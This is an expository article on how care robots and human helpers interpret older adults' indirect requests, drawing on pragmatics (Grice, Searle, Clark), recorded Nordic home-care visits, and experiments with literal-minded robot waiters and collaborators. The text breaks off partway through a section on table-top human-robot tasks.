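# Literal and intended meaning when care robots follow instructions from older adults

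## What an utterance says and what its speaker wants

A care robot helps a person with daily life or care, through physical action, speech or both. Suppose an older woman in an armchair says to one, "The tea's a long way away." She may only be remarking on where the tea is. She may be complaining about whoever put it there, or explaining why she hasn't drunk it. She may want the robot to bring it over, or to steady her while she walks over to get it. Her words fit all of these meanings, and the right response differs in nearly every case.

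The literal meaning of an utterance is what its words say, apart from why the speaker said them. The intended meaning is what the speaker wants the hearer to understand or do in response. Human helpers infer the intended meaning from the literal one so routinely that they seldom notice doing it. Pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context, is largely about explaining how they do this.

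### How a hearer gets beyond the words

The philosopher Paul Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, proposed that people in conversation expect one another to contribute what the shared purpose of the talk requires at that moment. He called this the cooperative principle. Its more specific maxims are to give as much information as the exchange needs, to avoid saying what you believe is false or have no evidence for, to be relevant, and to be clear. He saw these as ordinary rules of helping. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects an assistant to hand over four, not two or six. Someone mixing a cake does not expect to be handed a good book, or even an oven cloth, though the cloth may be welcome later.

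A hearer who trusts the speaker to cooperate can work out what the words leave unsaid. In one of Grice's examples, a man beside a stranded car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The reply would be irrelevant unless the passer-by thought the garage might be open and have petrol to sell. Grice calls what the passer-by conveys beyond the words a conversational implicature. An implicature requires that the hearer can presume the speaker is cooperating, that the remark fits this presumption only if the speaker has some further thought in mind, and that the speaker expects the hearer to be able to work this out.

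A hearer might reason about the tea like this: "She has told me how far away it is, but I can see that for myself, so I don't need to be told. She knows that I can cross the room easily and that she can't. So she would like me to bring it." Each step depends on facts that both of them know, and that each knows the other knows. If she doesn't know that the robot can carry a cup, this reasoning fails, and she is more likely to be only commenting on the distance.

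A speaker can also cancel an implicature without contradicting herself. The woman can say "The tea's a long way away, but leave it there, the walk does me good", because her words only imply the request. If she said "The tea's a long way away, and it's right here by my hand", she would contradict herself, because her words state the distance. Lecture notes from the University of Washington apply the same test to "That appears red". A speaker can add "and it is red" without contradiction, so doubt about the colour is not part of the sentence's meaning. Context can also cancel an implicature without anyone adding a word. If the woman has agreed with her physiotherapist to walk to the table every afternoon, a helper who knows this has little reason to take her remark about the tea as a request. Timing matters for a robot, because one that acts on the first plausible reading may set off for the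 tea before she has finished her sentence.

Grice described this reasoning in words, and the Rational Speech Acts model later expressed it in probabilities. Grice did not claim that it always leads to one answer. Several explanations of a remark may fit equally well, and then what the speaker implied is indeterminate. He also allowed that a speaker can imply something without positively intending the hearer to conclude it, as long as the speaker is willing to let the hearer do so. Many hints work this way, and the woman in the armchair may be pleased when the tea arrives even if she had not decided to ask for anything.

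### Indirect requests

Grice stated his maxims as if people talked mainly to exchange information, but he said the scheme needed widening to cover attempts to influence what others do, such as requests. The philosopher John Searle (1975), in *Indirect Speech Acts*, pointed out that a speaker can mean what they say and also mean something more. Someone who says "I want you to do it" states a want and thereby makes a request. An indirect request, in this sense, is one made by an utterance whose literal meaning is a question or a statement.

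In *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts*, the psychologist Herbert Clark (1979) gave the example "This soup needs salt". At the dinner table, a speaker can use this assertion about the soup to request the salt, and so mean both. A speaker can also do more than two things with one sentence, and "Haven't you forgotten to clean your room?" can be used to remind, ask and scold. More than one reading of the tea remark can therefore be right, since a woman who wants her tea may also want it known that somebody left it in an inconvenient place.

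To study how people reply, Clark ran five experiments in which 950 local merchants received ordinary requests for information by telephone. Clark concluded that speakers sometimes mean the literal question seriously and expect an answer to it as well ("Yes, I can. It's six"), while at other times they ask it only as a form, and "It's six" is enough. Clark also cites another researcher, who asked 61 students on a Californian campus whether they could tell her the time. Thirty-one of them answered both the literal question and the request. If the speaker was making a request, a cooperative hearer cannot say "Yes, I can" and stop. The reply has to address the request, which is the last meaning in the chain, but it need not be verbal, so someone asked to pass the salt can answer fully by handing it over.

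Some indirect requests are much easier to recognise than others. Conventional ones, such as "Can you...?", have a fixed form that listeners normally hear as a request. Hints, such as "I'm thirsty" or the remark about the tea, have no fixed form, and only context marks them as requests. The linguist Jerrold Sadock, in *Speech Acts*, describes a test for telling the two apart. English speakers can put "please" inside the conventional forms ("Can you please take out the garbage?") but not inside a hint. Nobody would say "It's please cold in here" or "The tea's please a long way away".

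Hints also seem to take more work to understand than conventional requests such as "Can you pass the salt?", because the hearer has no convention to rely on. Sadock lays out nine steps by which a hearer could reason from that question to a request, starting from the thought that the speaker has asked about an ability the hearer plainly has. On one view that Sadock reports, the hearer in practice knows the convention and goes straight to the last step.

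In *Autistic and non-autistic adults use discourse context to determine a speaker's intention*, Frost, Nagano and Zane (2024) review evidence that children understand "Can you...?" requests from about the age of two, but begin to understand hints only between about four and six, and then imperfectly. They give the example of a passenger who says "It's cold in here" in a car with a broken heater. If the passenger knows that the heater is broken, and the driver knows that the passenger knows, the sentence is a comment. If the passenger doesn't know, it may well be a request to turn the heater on. In their experiment, 26 autistic and 26 non-autistic students read short stories that ended in such remarks and chose whether a comment or a request was the better paraphrase. Students who scored higher on a test of identifying emotions chose correctly more often, while an autism diagnosis made no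 detectable difference. Reading a story is simpler than listening to a tired person across a room, but the car example shows that understanding a hint requires keeping track of what the speaker knows as well as the facts.

### Softening and irony

People take the extra trouble to speak indirectly largely to be polite. In *Politeness*, Brown and Levinson (1987) found striking parallels in how speakers of different languages build polite utterances, and traced them to a shared wish to protect one another's "face", which is roughly their standing and their freedom from imposition. A request imposes by definition, but asking whether the hearer is able or willing lets the hearer decline without embarrassment. A hint gives the speaker a way out too. Brown and Levinson call hinting going "off the record", and according to a course page from the Hong Kong Polytechnic University (PolyU), the speaker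 can then plausibly deny having made a request. This is clearly useful to someone who dislikes needing help.

Speakers who ask openly can still soften the request with a hedge, such as "a bit", "just" or "if it's no trouble". Wilamová (2005), in *On the function of hedging devices in negatively polite discourse*, sorted 98 hedges from the dialogue of two David Lodge novels by function. Words like "just" and "a bit" make the imposition seem smaller. Tags like "if you like" are worded as conditions but don't set any. Phrases like "I suppose" can signal either real indecision or only good manners. Invented conversations among academics are weak evidence of how often older people hedge, but the functions are familiar. When a man asks a robot to "just move that cushion a bit, if it's no trouble", he is not asking it to check first whether it would be any trouble. "A bit" may be only polite, or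 he may really want the cushion moved only slightly. The wording alone does not show which he means, and neither does his entitlement, that is, how far he presents the request as one he has a right to make.

An ironic speaker says something they do not mean, often the opposite of what they think, and expects the hearer to notice. In Grice's example, a man says "X is a fine friend" to people who know that X has just betrayed him. Someone making an indirect request, by contrast, normally means the literal words and something more.

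### When the situation changes and the sentence does not

If context matters this much, the same sentence should be a question in one place and a request in another. In *Reasoning Requirements for Indirect Speech Act Interpretation*, Sarathy, Tsuetaki and colleagues (2020) searched for such cases by hand in more than 15,000 utterances from over 50 hours of recordings of people working on tasks together. In these tasks, one person guided another through a virtual environment, directed a remotely operated robot as it arranged real objects, or told another person what to build in Minecraft. They found 20 pairs of identical or nearly identical utterances in which one was an indirect request and the other was not. That number is small, but it counts only matched pairs, so it doesn't show how rare indirect requests are.

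Their opening example is "Can you open the door?", which is usually a request. When a caregiver says it to a physically disabled person, it may be a sincere question about ability.

Before treating "Can you do this?" as a request, a listener has to establish four preconditions, which the researchers took from an analysis that Gretchen Brown published in 1980:

- the speaker wants the listener to do the action;
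- the speaker believes that the listener is capable of it;
- the speaker believes that the listener is willing;
- the speaker believes that the listener has an obligation to do it.

Three of the four concern the speaker's beliefs about the listener, which the listener cannot observe and has to infer from other evidence. Sarathy and colleagues name four sources: what the current task requires, the roles of the two parties, what they have recently said and done, and who and what is present. They wrote the reasoning as a logic program that treats a question as a question unless something shows that the speaker did not want an answer, and as a request only if there is positive evidence that it is one.

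One of their worked examples has a leader and a follower arranging objects. The task requires grabbing things, the leader can see that the follower has arms, and the follower has already grabbed a box when told to, so "Can you grab the box?" is a request. Without the visible arms and the earlier success, the leader might really be asking whether the follower can do it. In the first weeks with a new care robot, its owner may have very little idea what it can do, so "Can you carry a cup?" could be a literal question.

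Sarathy and colleagues contrast their approach with an earlier design for service robots. Under that design, a robot that judged an action feasible would treat the utterance as a request and act at once, whatever the speaker believed about its abilities. Their own program covers the 20 pairs they used to develop it, and they left tests on new material and the effects of politeness to later work. The program is better evidence of what a listener needs to know than of how often a machine would get the answer right.

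### Two errors and three responses

A robot makes an over-literal error when it acts on the speaker's words but misses what the speaker wanted. For example, a woman asks, "Can you reach my glasses?", and the robot replies that it can but stays where it is. A robot makes an over-inferential error when it acts on a want or need that the speaker did not have or did not mean to convey. For example, a man at the window remarks that it's getting dark early, and the robot draws the curtains while he is still watching the street.

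The first error leaves the woman without her glasses and makes her ask again, probably more bluntly than she wanted to. The second makes a small decision for the man. The two errors may not be equally serious, and if the request concerned a glass of water, a locked door or a dose of medicine instead of the curtains, either one could be much worse than the other.

When an utterance is unclear, a robot can act on the words, act on an inference, or ask a clarification question to find out which reading is right before it acts. If the words are only a statement, acting on them may mean just agreeing that the tea is a long way away. In Clark's terms, a reply such as "Which museum?" is cooperative even though the speaker was not expecting it. However, asking "Would you like me to bring you the tea?" obliges the woman to accept or refuse help openly, which she may have hinted to avoid.

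### From speech to action

*Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (Qiu, Liu and Hao, 2026) describes how recent care robots handle speech. Speech recognition software turns the sound into text and passes it to a language model, an AI system trained on text that can interpret utterances and, in a robot, choose actions. In most of these robots, the language model only composes a spoken reply. In a few, it matches what the person said to one of a limited set of functions, such as ones for feeding or guided exercise. A robot with no function for fetching a cup will not fetch the tea, even if its language model interprets the hint correctly.

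Much of the evidence that Sarathy and colleagues list never reaches the language model. Qiu and colleagues found that these robots work mainly by voice and still make limited use of sight and other senses. A system that receives only the sentence about the tea has no information about the table, the armchair or the walking frame. Some robots also need the user to say a name before they respond, which people do not usually do when they hint. One study of people with dementia found that having to say the name added to the mental effort.

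Qiu and colleagues also separate errors in the language model's inference from failures that begin elsewhere, such as speech recognition errors or a user's difficulty in hearing the robot. If the software transcribes "tea" as "key", the woman may correct the error by repeating herself more clearly. But when the software transcribes every word correctly and the robot still treats her request as small talk, repeating the same sentence louder gives it no new information about what she wants.

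## How older people ask for help: recorded home-help visits in Denmark and Sweden

A human helper can also hear every word of a request and still not help the speaker. This happened during recorded visits by the Danish home help service, a public programme whose assistants wash, clean and cook for people who can't manage alone. Heinemann (2006), in *‘Will you or can’t you?’*, analysed nine and a half hours of recordings from 13 visits that would have taken place without the study. The visits involved four care recipients, men and women in their early eighties, and six female assistants.

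Heinemann used conversation analysis, in which researchers transcribe talk in detail, including pauses and overlaps, and then look at how each person treats what the other has just said. For example, if a woman says something and her assistant puts down a tin of biscuits to fetch a pillow, the assistant has treated it as a request, whatever its grammatical form.

Care recipients made most of the 69 requests in the collection, and assistants made a few to each other. The requests were for small tasks, such as closing a door, taking away a plate or arranging a pillow, and none was clearly outside an assistant's job. Thirty-five were positive questions ("Will you...?" or "May I...?") and 34 were negative ones (mostly "Can't you...?"). The assistants responded very differently to the two forms.

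| | "Will you...?" or "May I...?" (35 requests) | "Can't you...?" and similar (34 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker softened the request | 28 | 2 |
| Participants treated the task as outside the routine | 27 | 0 |
| Participants treated the task as routine | 0 | 28 |
| Assistant resisted | 28 | 0 |
| Assistant complied without resisting | 7 | 34 |

Some assistants resisted a request even as they carried it out. One woman asked an assistant to tuck a blanket well in around her. The assistant did so, then remarked that it wasn't winter, and the woman had to explain that what mattered was whether she was cold. Another assistant took away an empty plate at once but joked that she didn't want to be kind, because the woman had called her kind when asking. The figure of 34 out of 34 also needs a small correction, because it includes a woman who wanted her brown brush and comb. Her assistant looked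 for them, couldn't find them and went back to the brush she had been using.

### Claiming a right to ask

Heinemann explains the difference by entitlement. Someone who asks "Will you...?" is asking whether the assistant is willing, so she could refuse simply because she would rather not, while "May I...?" is a request for permission. The care recipients usually softened these requests further with Danish equivalents of "please" or "be kind", and when they gave a reason, it concerned that particular moment. In these ways they presented the request as one they had no right to make.

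A speaker who asks "Can't you...?" assumes the assistant can do the task and implies that she should have done it already. One woman asked an assistant who was washing her in bed, "Can't you turn on the overhead light?" The assistant said yes, finished washing her, threw away the cloth and switched on the light, remarking that she always had to be told.

Another woman asked, "Won't you give me one more pillow in the back", and added that she hadn't got the one she usually had when she ate. "Won't you" is about willingness, so her claim to the pillow was a little weaker than if she had said "Can't you". She strengthened it by mentioning her routine, before the assistant had shown any reluctance. The assistant put down the biscuits and brought the pillow.

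### The napkin and the chair

In the first of two extracts where the positive form meets resistance, a woman is eating a lunch the assistant has just cooked. As the assistant passes through the living room, the woman compliments her on the food, which gets her attention. The woman then points at her napkin and asks, "Would you please be kind enough to tuck it down to me?" The assistant stops, turns and looks at her. About half a second passes before the woman explains that the napkin keeps falling down. The assistant starts towards her and asks whether she can't get her arm up there herself. The woman says she can't. The assistant tucks the napkin in, not very well according to Heinemann, and the woman thanks her.

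Taken literally, the woman asked whether the assistant was willing to be kind. The assistant's reply makes sense only if she understood that the woman wanted her napkin tucked in. The assistant questioned whether the woman needed help with it. None of the four preconditions in Sarathy and colleagues' program covers this, since a speaker can want something done, and believe that the listener is able, willing and obliged to do it, even if she can do it herself.

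The assistant may have had a good reason for asking. *Hantering av kommunikativa problem i flerspråkiga möten i äldreomsorgen* (Jansson, 2025), a study of care homes where staff and residents speak different languages, describes Swedish guidelines that tell staff to build on the abilities people still have. A care robot might have similar instructions. Even so, the woman had to say what her arm could no longer do before anyone tucked in a napkin.

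In the second extract, two assistants have tried to get a woman to stand so that they can change her incontinence pad. She got up, asked at once to sit down again, and is now perched awkwardly on the edge of her chair. She says she is shaking too much to stand. One assistant replies that in that case she will have to sit in the used pad. "Yeah but then I just need to get a bit further in," the woman says. About three seconds pass. The assistant who mentioned the used pad fans the clean one in front of the other two and starts to walk away. The other assistant stays but does not help the woman get further into the chair.

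The woman's sentence literally means that she needs to be further back, and it doesn't mention anyone moving her. The assistant beside her has just watched her fail to stand and can see where she is sitting, but doesn't treat the sentence as a request and leaves her on the edge of her chair. The assistant behaves as if she had taken the sentence too literally, even though she is human, has the woman in full view and isn't relying on speech recognition software. At the same moment, the assistant said something that the transcriber couldn't make out. It is impossible to tell from a recording whether she missed the request or recognised it and stayed where she was.

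The woman tries again with "May I ask to get a bit further into the chair?", which literally asks permission to ask. This time the assistant answers before she has finished and tells her to just move herself. "Yeah if only I could," says the woman. The assistant says that she can't help. The woman replies that of course the assistant can, and that she really means she doesn't want to.

When the woman recast her statement as a request, she got a response but no help. Heinemann notes that the assistant's "I can't" was partly true, because moving this woman took two people. The woman was helped when the second assistant came back, but nobody had told her that two people were needed. If the first assistant had explained this and called her colleague back, the argument over whether the assistant was unwilling might never have started. A care robot that is too weak to lift someone will be in the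 same position, and "I can't" on its own would be just as poor an answer.

Heinemann warns that these extracts make the assistants look worse than they were. Requests were a sensitive part of the visits, and most of the time the assistants and the older people were much friendlier with each other.

### Why the politer requests did worse

Politeness research would suggest the opposite result, since one might expect politer requests to succeed more often. Brown and Levinson judged "Couldn't you pass the salt?" to be less polite than "Could you pass the salt?", and people who rated 18 types of request in an experiment by Clark and Schunk agreed.

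In most of Heinemann's cases, the assistants were less busy when they heard the positive form, so a heavier workload doesn't explain its use. The woman with the napkin waited until the assistant was walking past with nothing in hand, whereas the woman who wanted the light on asked while the assistant was washing her. The type of task doesn't explain the difference either, since it is hard to see why someone should have a right to an extra pillow but not to a well-tucked blanket.

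Heinemann's explanation is that each assistant went along with the speaker's stance. The assistant treated a request as a right if the speaker presented it as one, and refused if the speaker left room for refusal. On this view, the two people settle the speaker's entitlement as they talk, rather than starting with a fixed one.

This is plausible, but the recordings are also consistent with other explanations. People may choose the politer form because they already expect trouble, which Heinemann raises as a possibility and does not rule out. For example, a woman who has learned that an assistant grumbles about blankets may ask that assistant more carefully, in which case the grumbling explains the wording. People also tend to use the negative form for routine tasks. Perhaps assistants readily do what they normally do anyway, and would have turned on the light just as promptly if asked "Will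 you...?".

On any of these accounts, the form of a request is poor evidence of how much the speaker wanted the thing. Nothing in the extracts suggests that the woman who asked elaborately about her napkin wanted it less than the other woman wanted her pillow. So if a care robot ranks two waiting requests by how firmly the speakers put them, it will be ranking them by how confident the speakers were about asking. A robot trained to respond as these assistants did would also question four out of every five requests that began with "Will you...?" or "May I...?".

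### What a hedge can mean

Anna Lindström (2005) found a similar pattern in Sweden. In *Language as social action*, she compared the imperatives and questions that older people used to ask home helpers for practical assistance. A person who uses an imperative claims to be entitled to the help, while one who asks a question leaves that less certain. The helpers in her recordings rarely refused, though they sometimes showed reluctance. The older people still often gave reasons for asking or made their requests less direct, even though the service existed to carry out such requests.

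A blunt imperative does not necessarily signal annoyance or urgency either. In *Imperatives in Swedish medical consultations*, Jan Lindström, Camilla Lindholm and colleagues examined 123 imperatives that doctors used in 20 hours of recordings from Sweden and Finland. During physical examinations, doctors tended to phrase the first instruction another way and use a bare imperative for a later step. One doctor asked a patient, "can you go down like this", then told her to get up once she was squatting. The comparison with care recipients is loose, because here doctors were instructing patients. But someone who says "lift" to a care robot halfway through a transfer from bed to chair may only be naming the next step.

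Speakers may also hedge because they foresee practical obstacles. Curl and Drew (2008), in *Contingency and Action*, compared British telephone calls between family and friends with calls to doctors outside surgery hours. Forms such as "Can you...?" were most common among family and friends, and "I wonder if..." was most common in calls to the doctor. They concluded that the choice depends less on the setting than on what the caller thinks might stand in the way of the request, such as the doctor being unable to come out at night.

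Some of these callers described problems that sound grave but did not treat them as serious. One described an 83-year-old who had been unable to keep food or drink down for more than three days, and another an asthmatic child who still had trouble breathing after taking medicine. Curl and Drew point to other research on how delicate it is for patients to make a diagnosis, which is the doctor's job. This is the most worrying form of the mistake for a care robot, because a robot that took a tentative manner as a sign of a small need could put off a request that it should pass to a nurse at once.

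Older people also hold back out of consideration for their helpers. Harnett, Möllergren and Jönson (2024), in *The use of home care as relational work*, interviewed 36 home-care users in southern Sweden, aged 68 to 96, and observed 15 occasions of care in six homes. The users described praising staff, keeping complaints to themselves, preparing for visits to save the staff time, and pretending not to notice when a visit ended early. Some declined services they had been granted, so refusing help can also be an act of consideration. One 89-year-old woman said goodbye to staff with "Five stars!". When she thought they had done badly, she pretended to cough or went to the bathroom as they were leaving, so that they wouldn't notice she hadn't said it.

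Home-care users in Sweden have a formal decision listing the services they are due, yet many still feel they should not ask too much of the staff. They also meet an average of 16 different staff members in a fortnight. A request such as "the pillow I usually get" is clear only to someone who knows which pillow that is, so with this many staff, the user may have to ask as if for the first time. What users feel able to ask for can also depend on who comes. *Home Care in the Daily Lives of Older People*, the protocol for a two-year Swedish study, gives the example of users working out which staff will take out the rubbish, a task that is not officially included.

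A man who asks a helper to move his cushion "if it's no trouble" may doubt his right to ask, expect some obstacle, want to spare the helper, or not mind much whether it gets moved. A robot would need other evidence to tell which he means, such as whether he asks again, whether he has already tried to do it himself, and whether the task is part of his normal day. When a task is as easy and reversible as moving a cushion, the robot can simply do it.

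This evidence is narrow. Four care recipients produced most of Heinemann's requests, and she doesn't say how many came from each, so one forthright person could account for a large share of the "Can't you...?" questions. She limits her conclusions to Danish and to home help, and thinks the negative form is probably more common there than in ordinary conversation because the care recipients depend on the assistants. "Can't you...?" may also sound more irritable to English speakers than the Danish form does to Danes. Harnett and colleagues rely mostly on what users told them and did not hear from the staff. The Nordic services are largely public and cost users little, so older people who pay an agency by the hour or depend on a daughter may feel differently about what they can ask for. Every helper in these studies was human. A machine doesn't get tired or hurt, so people may see no reason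 to spare it, though some may hedge from habit.

### Asking with few shared words

Jansson, Plejert and Lindholm (2019), in *The social organization of assistance in multilingual interaction in Swedish residential care*, studied three women in Swedish care homes who, unlike the speakers discussed so far, shared few or no words with many of their caregivers. In just over 13 hours of video involving 26 caregivers, they found 134 instances of a resident seeking practical help. Many went easily, but in about 20 the resident and caregiver needed a long series of hints and guesses.

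The residents usually spoke their own language or a little Swedish while pointing or miming, and they made their discomfort audible. One of them, Ani, picked two used paper napkins off her walking frame, crumpled them, pointed towards the bathroom and mimed throwing something down. In Farsi, which her caregiver hardly knew, she said "trash" and "in the toilet". The caregiver held out her palm for the napkins, said "the trash bin" in Swedish to check, and went to throw them away. Ani did not confirm the bin in words, but she stood up and they left for lunch. The caregiver could see everything she needed to interpret the request, and she sensibly did not take it to mean putting the napkins down the toilet.

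Samira, who spoke Arabic and no Swedish, had a harder time. Somebody had squeezed a large duvet bag onto the top shelf inside her linen cupboard, and she wanted it on top of the cupboard, where there was more room. Her caregiver, Rafa, spoke Kurdish, which shares the word for "chair" with Arabic, so Rafa soon understood that she should fetch a chair and climb up. Then Samira raised her arms and said "up". Rafa took this to mean the shelf and pushed the bag back in. Samira shrieked that this was wrong, so Rafa took the bag out and gave it to her so that she could show what she meant. Samira turned it round and handed it back, and Rafa tried the shelf again. Samira called "up" even more loudly, pushing at the air with a raised hand, and Rafa finally thought of the top of the cupboard. She said "on the top", glanced at Samira for agreement and put the bag there. They ended up holding hands and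 smiling.

"Up" could have meant either place, and Rafa chose the wrong one twice. She recovered because she kept looking at Samira between attempts and stopped when Samira objected. A robot that worked only by voice would have heard little more than "up" and "not like that". It would not have seen Samira's raised arms or that the bulky bag didn't fit on the shelf.

The third resident, Alina, was in bed and had rung for help. She wanted her heating pad turned up, but she spoke Russian and some broken Swedish, and couldn't find the Swedish word for "heating pad". She said "my warm" and pointed to the foot of the bed. The pad was hidden under the bedclothes, and a relative had brought it, so the caregiver, Dora, would not expect it there. Dora suggested the pillow under Alina's head, then a small pillow, then a warm blanket. Alina said "cable", and Dora thought something needed charging. Finally,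 Alina said the warm thing was lying on her foot, and Dora lifted the covers and found it. She still asked whether to turn it up, and Alina told her to set it to three.

Dora phrased most of her guesses as questions, so each wrong guess took a few seconds and tried Alina's patience slightly but did little other harm. Guessing aloud also lets a person who can't produce a word answer with a yes, a no or a wave of the hand. If a robot had asked "What would you like?" each time, Alina would still have had to find the word herself.

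In an example from Jansson's later study, a caregiver avoided a wrong inference by asking a question. A Russian-speaking resident named Vera wanted to take a jar of honey on a day trip. The caregiver, Rita, found the jar and held it out, and Vera put her hand on the lid. Rita asked whether she should open it. Vera said no, tapped the lid and twisted it. She wanted to be sure it was shut, since it was going into her rucksack. Rita felt the lid too and assured her that it was tightly closed. It would have been reasonable to take Vera's hand on the lid as a request to open the jar, but opening it would have been the opposite of what she wanted.

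Asking did not always work. In the same study, Rana, an Arabic speaker in a wheelchair, wanted her laundry basket from the laundry room. She pointed down the corridor and mimed putting things into something. Her caregiver, Sara, bent down to her, asked twice in Swedish what she wanted, and then asked her to show it with her hands. The basket was behind a door, so Sara could not see what Rana was pointing at. Sara had worked on the unit for only about a week and may not have known that Rana often worried about her laundry while it was away. Sara said she didn't know what Rana wanted and looked round for a colleague to ask.

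## What happened when a robot waiter took every request literally

Sara could not work out what Rana wanted, but she could tell that Rana was asking for something. A robot that acts only on literal meaning does not recognise an indirect request as a request at all. This would hardly matter if people gave robots plain commands, and they might, because people speak indirectly largely to be polite and a machine has no feelings to protect. In *Thank You for Sharing that Interesting Fact!*, Williams, Thames and colleagues (2018) tested how people speak to robots, using one that took indirect requests literally.

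### Eleven failed attempts to order water

The 49 participants were aged 19 to 69, with an average age of 34, and each did one of two tasks. In the restaurant task, the participant ordered three courses from a small wheeled robot, which drove to a nearby room and came back with a card for each dish. In the demolition task, the participant had the same robot knock down three coloured towers of cans, an activity that lacks the long-established manners people have for ordering food. In both tasks, an experimenter in another room operated the robot, a method called Wizard of Oz.

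For about half the participants, the robot carried out indirect requests as if they were commands. For the rest, it responded to the literal question or statement and did nothing else. It answered "Could you...?" with "Yes, I am able to do that", "Could I get...?" with "Yes, that is permissible", and "I'd like..." with "Thank you for sharing that interesting fact". Commands such as "Bring me a salad" and the single word "salad" worked for everyone.

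One participant asked "Can I have one water?" twice, and the robot answered both times that this was allowed. When the participant tried "I'll take one water", the robot thanked them for an interesting prediction. The participant asked whether the robot could bring the water, then said "I would like to have one water". After staying silent for 16 seconds, the participant tried again with "please" and then asked, "So can you do it?" The robot said yes and asked for the order. After eleven failed attempts, "My order is water" worked. The participant then ordered cakes and noodles in the same way.

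Overall, 52% of the 295 utterances about the task were indirect requests. The robot's failures probably inflated this figure, since someone whose indirect request fails may well try another. The average share per participant was a little lower, at 46%. It differed much more between tasks, averaging 75% in the restaurant and 16% in the demolition task. People are used to asking politely for meals and drinks, so users of a care robot that brings them may well speak to it more like the restaurant customers.

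When Williams and colleagues asked how appropriate a direct command would have been, the median answer was 10 out of 10, with no significant difference between the two tasks. So the customers don't seem to have avoided commands because they thought them rude. "Can I have...?" may be what people usually say when they order food.

Many participants changed their wording when the robot failed to respond. The median share of indirect requests was 100% with the robot that understood them and 40% with the literal robot. Afterwards, 34 of the 49 participants said they would phrase their commands differently next time. Seven of them clearly meant more directly, and all seven had used the literal robot. One of these planned to speak to it "very literally, not like a human". Another six wanted to be less direct, mostly out of curiosity, and the other 21 didn't make clear which they meant. The researchers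 had predicted that people would prefer to keep speaking indirectly even to a robot that couldn't understand them. They concluded that their results did not support this, because participants might have behaved differently if they had been told the robot's limits at the start.

Participants needed a median of six utterances to complete the task with the literal robot and four with the other robot. The task had only three orders, so one or two indirect requests could account for that gap. Participants also rated the literal robot lower on ten measures. For example, its median score was 8 out of 10 for ease of interaction and 7 for comprehension, while the other robot scored 10 on both. These are still good scores for a robot that failed to act on a request for water, but it delivered only cards, and participants did not need a drink. Someone who did would probably have rated it lower.

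The robot also behaved more oddly than literal interpretation required. It had asked for an order, and "I would like to have one water" is a reasonable answer. It accepted "salad", which isn't literally a command either. It never explained what it would accept. If it had said, "I only follow commands, such as 'Bring me water'", the participant might have got the water on the second attempt.

### Teaching a robot the conventions

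Williams and colleagues had already been working on a solution. Briggs, Williams and Scheutz (2017) reported that people tend to phrase their instructions to robots indirectly, especially in settings with established conventions. Their paper included an early analysis of the restaurant data, so its support for the restaurant result is only partly independent. They also described a method for inferring what the speaker intends, and showed that it could handle every indirect request in their experiments.

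The method uses rules that programmers write in advance. Briggs and Scheutz, in *Strategies and Mechanisms to Enable Dialogue Agents to Respond Appropriately*, demonstrate it on a small humanoid robot. Each rule matches a form of utterance in a given context to a literal meaning and an intended meaning. If someone says "Can you stop?" while the robot is turning, it goes through these steps:

1. The language software identifies the utterance as a yes-or-no question from this speaker about whether the robot is capable of stopping.
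2. The robot finds the rule for that form and context.
3. According to the rule, the literal meaning is that the speaker wants to know whether the robot can stop. The robot checks its stored list of abilities, finds that it can, and says "Yes".
4. According to the same rule, the intended meaning is that the speaker wants the robot to stop. The robot adopts stopping as a goal, and stops.

A literal robot would go no further than the third step, so it would say "Yes" and keep turning.

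Replying to both the literal question and the intended request is often more polite. Briggs and Scheutz cite earlier research in which people preferred "Yes. Here you go" to "Here you go" alone. But if a busy robot answers "Could you grab me a glass of water?" with "Yes. Sorry, I am busy with a higher priority task", it sounds as if it has agreed and then changed its mind. The researchers fix this by having the robot begin the second sentence with "But". For "Would you mind getting off my foot?", they suggest skipping the literal question, since the speaker mainly wants the robot to move.

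The robot may also be unsure what the speaker said or meant. Williams, Briggs and colleagues, in *Going Beyond Literal Command-Based Instructions*, give each candidate interpretation a lower bound α and an upper bound β for how likely it is to be right. The robot then calculates a score:

λ = 1 + (β/γ) log₂(β/γ) + ((1 − α)/γ) log₂((1 − α)/γ), where γ = 1 + β − α

The score is close to 1 when the evidence clearly favours an interpretation or rules it out, and close to 0 when the evidence is evenly balanced or there is hardly any. The robot asks for clarification if the score is below 0.1. For example, bounds of 0.95 and 1 give a score of about 0.72, so the robot goes ahead. Bounds of 0.31 and 0.81 give a score below 0.01, so it asks. The robot applies this test first to the words it heard ("Did you say that...?") and then to what the speaker meant by them.

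In one example, a man called Jim tells a search-and-rescue robot that "Commander Z needs a medical kit". How the robot should interpret this depends partly on whether Jim believes the robot ranks below him. If the robot can't tell whether a speaker is giving an instruction or asking for information, it asks. The same problem could easily come up in a home. A daughter who says "Mum needs her tablets" may want the robot to fetch them, or only to tell her where they are.

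The method's main weakness is that it depends on programmers anticipating what people will say. In Briggs and Scheutz's demonstration, a statement with no special rule falls under a general one, which gives it only the literal meaning that the speaker wants the robot to believe it. If the woman in the armchair told this robot that the tea was a long way away, it would add this to its beliefs and leave the tea where it was. Sarathy and colleagues point out that indirect requests are notoriously difficult to compute when their meaning depends on context.

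An earlier version of the system was designed to go beyond fixed rules. In *A Hybrid Architectural Approach to Understanding and Appropriately Generating Indirect Speech Acts* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2013), the robot uses rules for conventional requests and slower reasoning about plans for less predictable remarks. For instance, when the robot asks Bob whether he knows where the mailroom is and Bob says "Follow me", it looks for a plan in which following him would get it to the mailroom, and adopts that plan if it finds one. This works because the robot already has the goal of reaching the mailroom, but when an older person drops a hint, the robot has to work out that person's goal.

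### Working with a robot at a table

In *Can you pass that tool?*, Zhang, Ratnayake and colleagues (2025) studied tasks that took longer than ordering food and required a person and a robot to cooperate throughout. Each of the 36 participants, whose average age was 24, sat across a table from a robot with a head, a torso and an arm. Each pair built a structure from foam bricks, sorted cubes and polished a hexagonal block, which the robot held and turned. In the sorting task, only the participant could feel how rough each cube was, and only the robot could read the code that identified the cube's version.

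Two experimenters secretly controlled the robot's speech and movements. It acted on indirect requests for half of the participants and only on commands for the other half. The literal robot replied to "Let's move on to the third column" with "It's a good suggestion" and did not respond to "And the last one".

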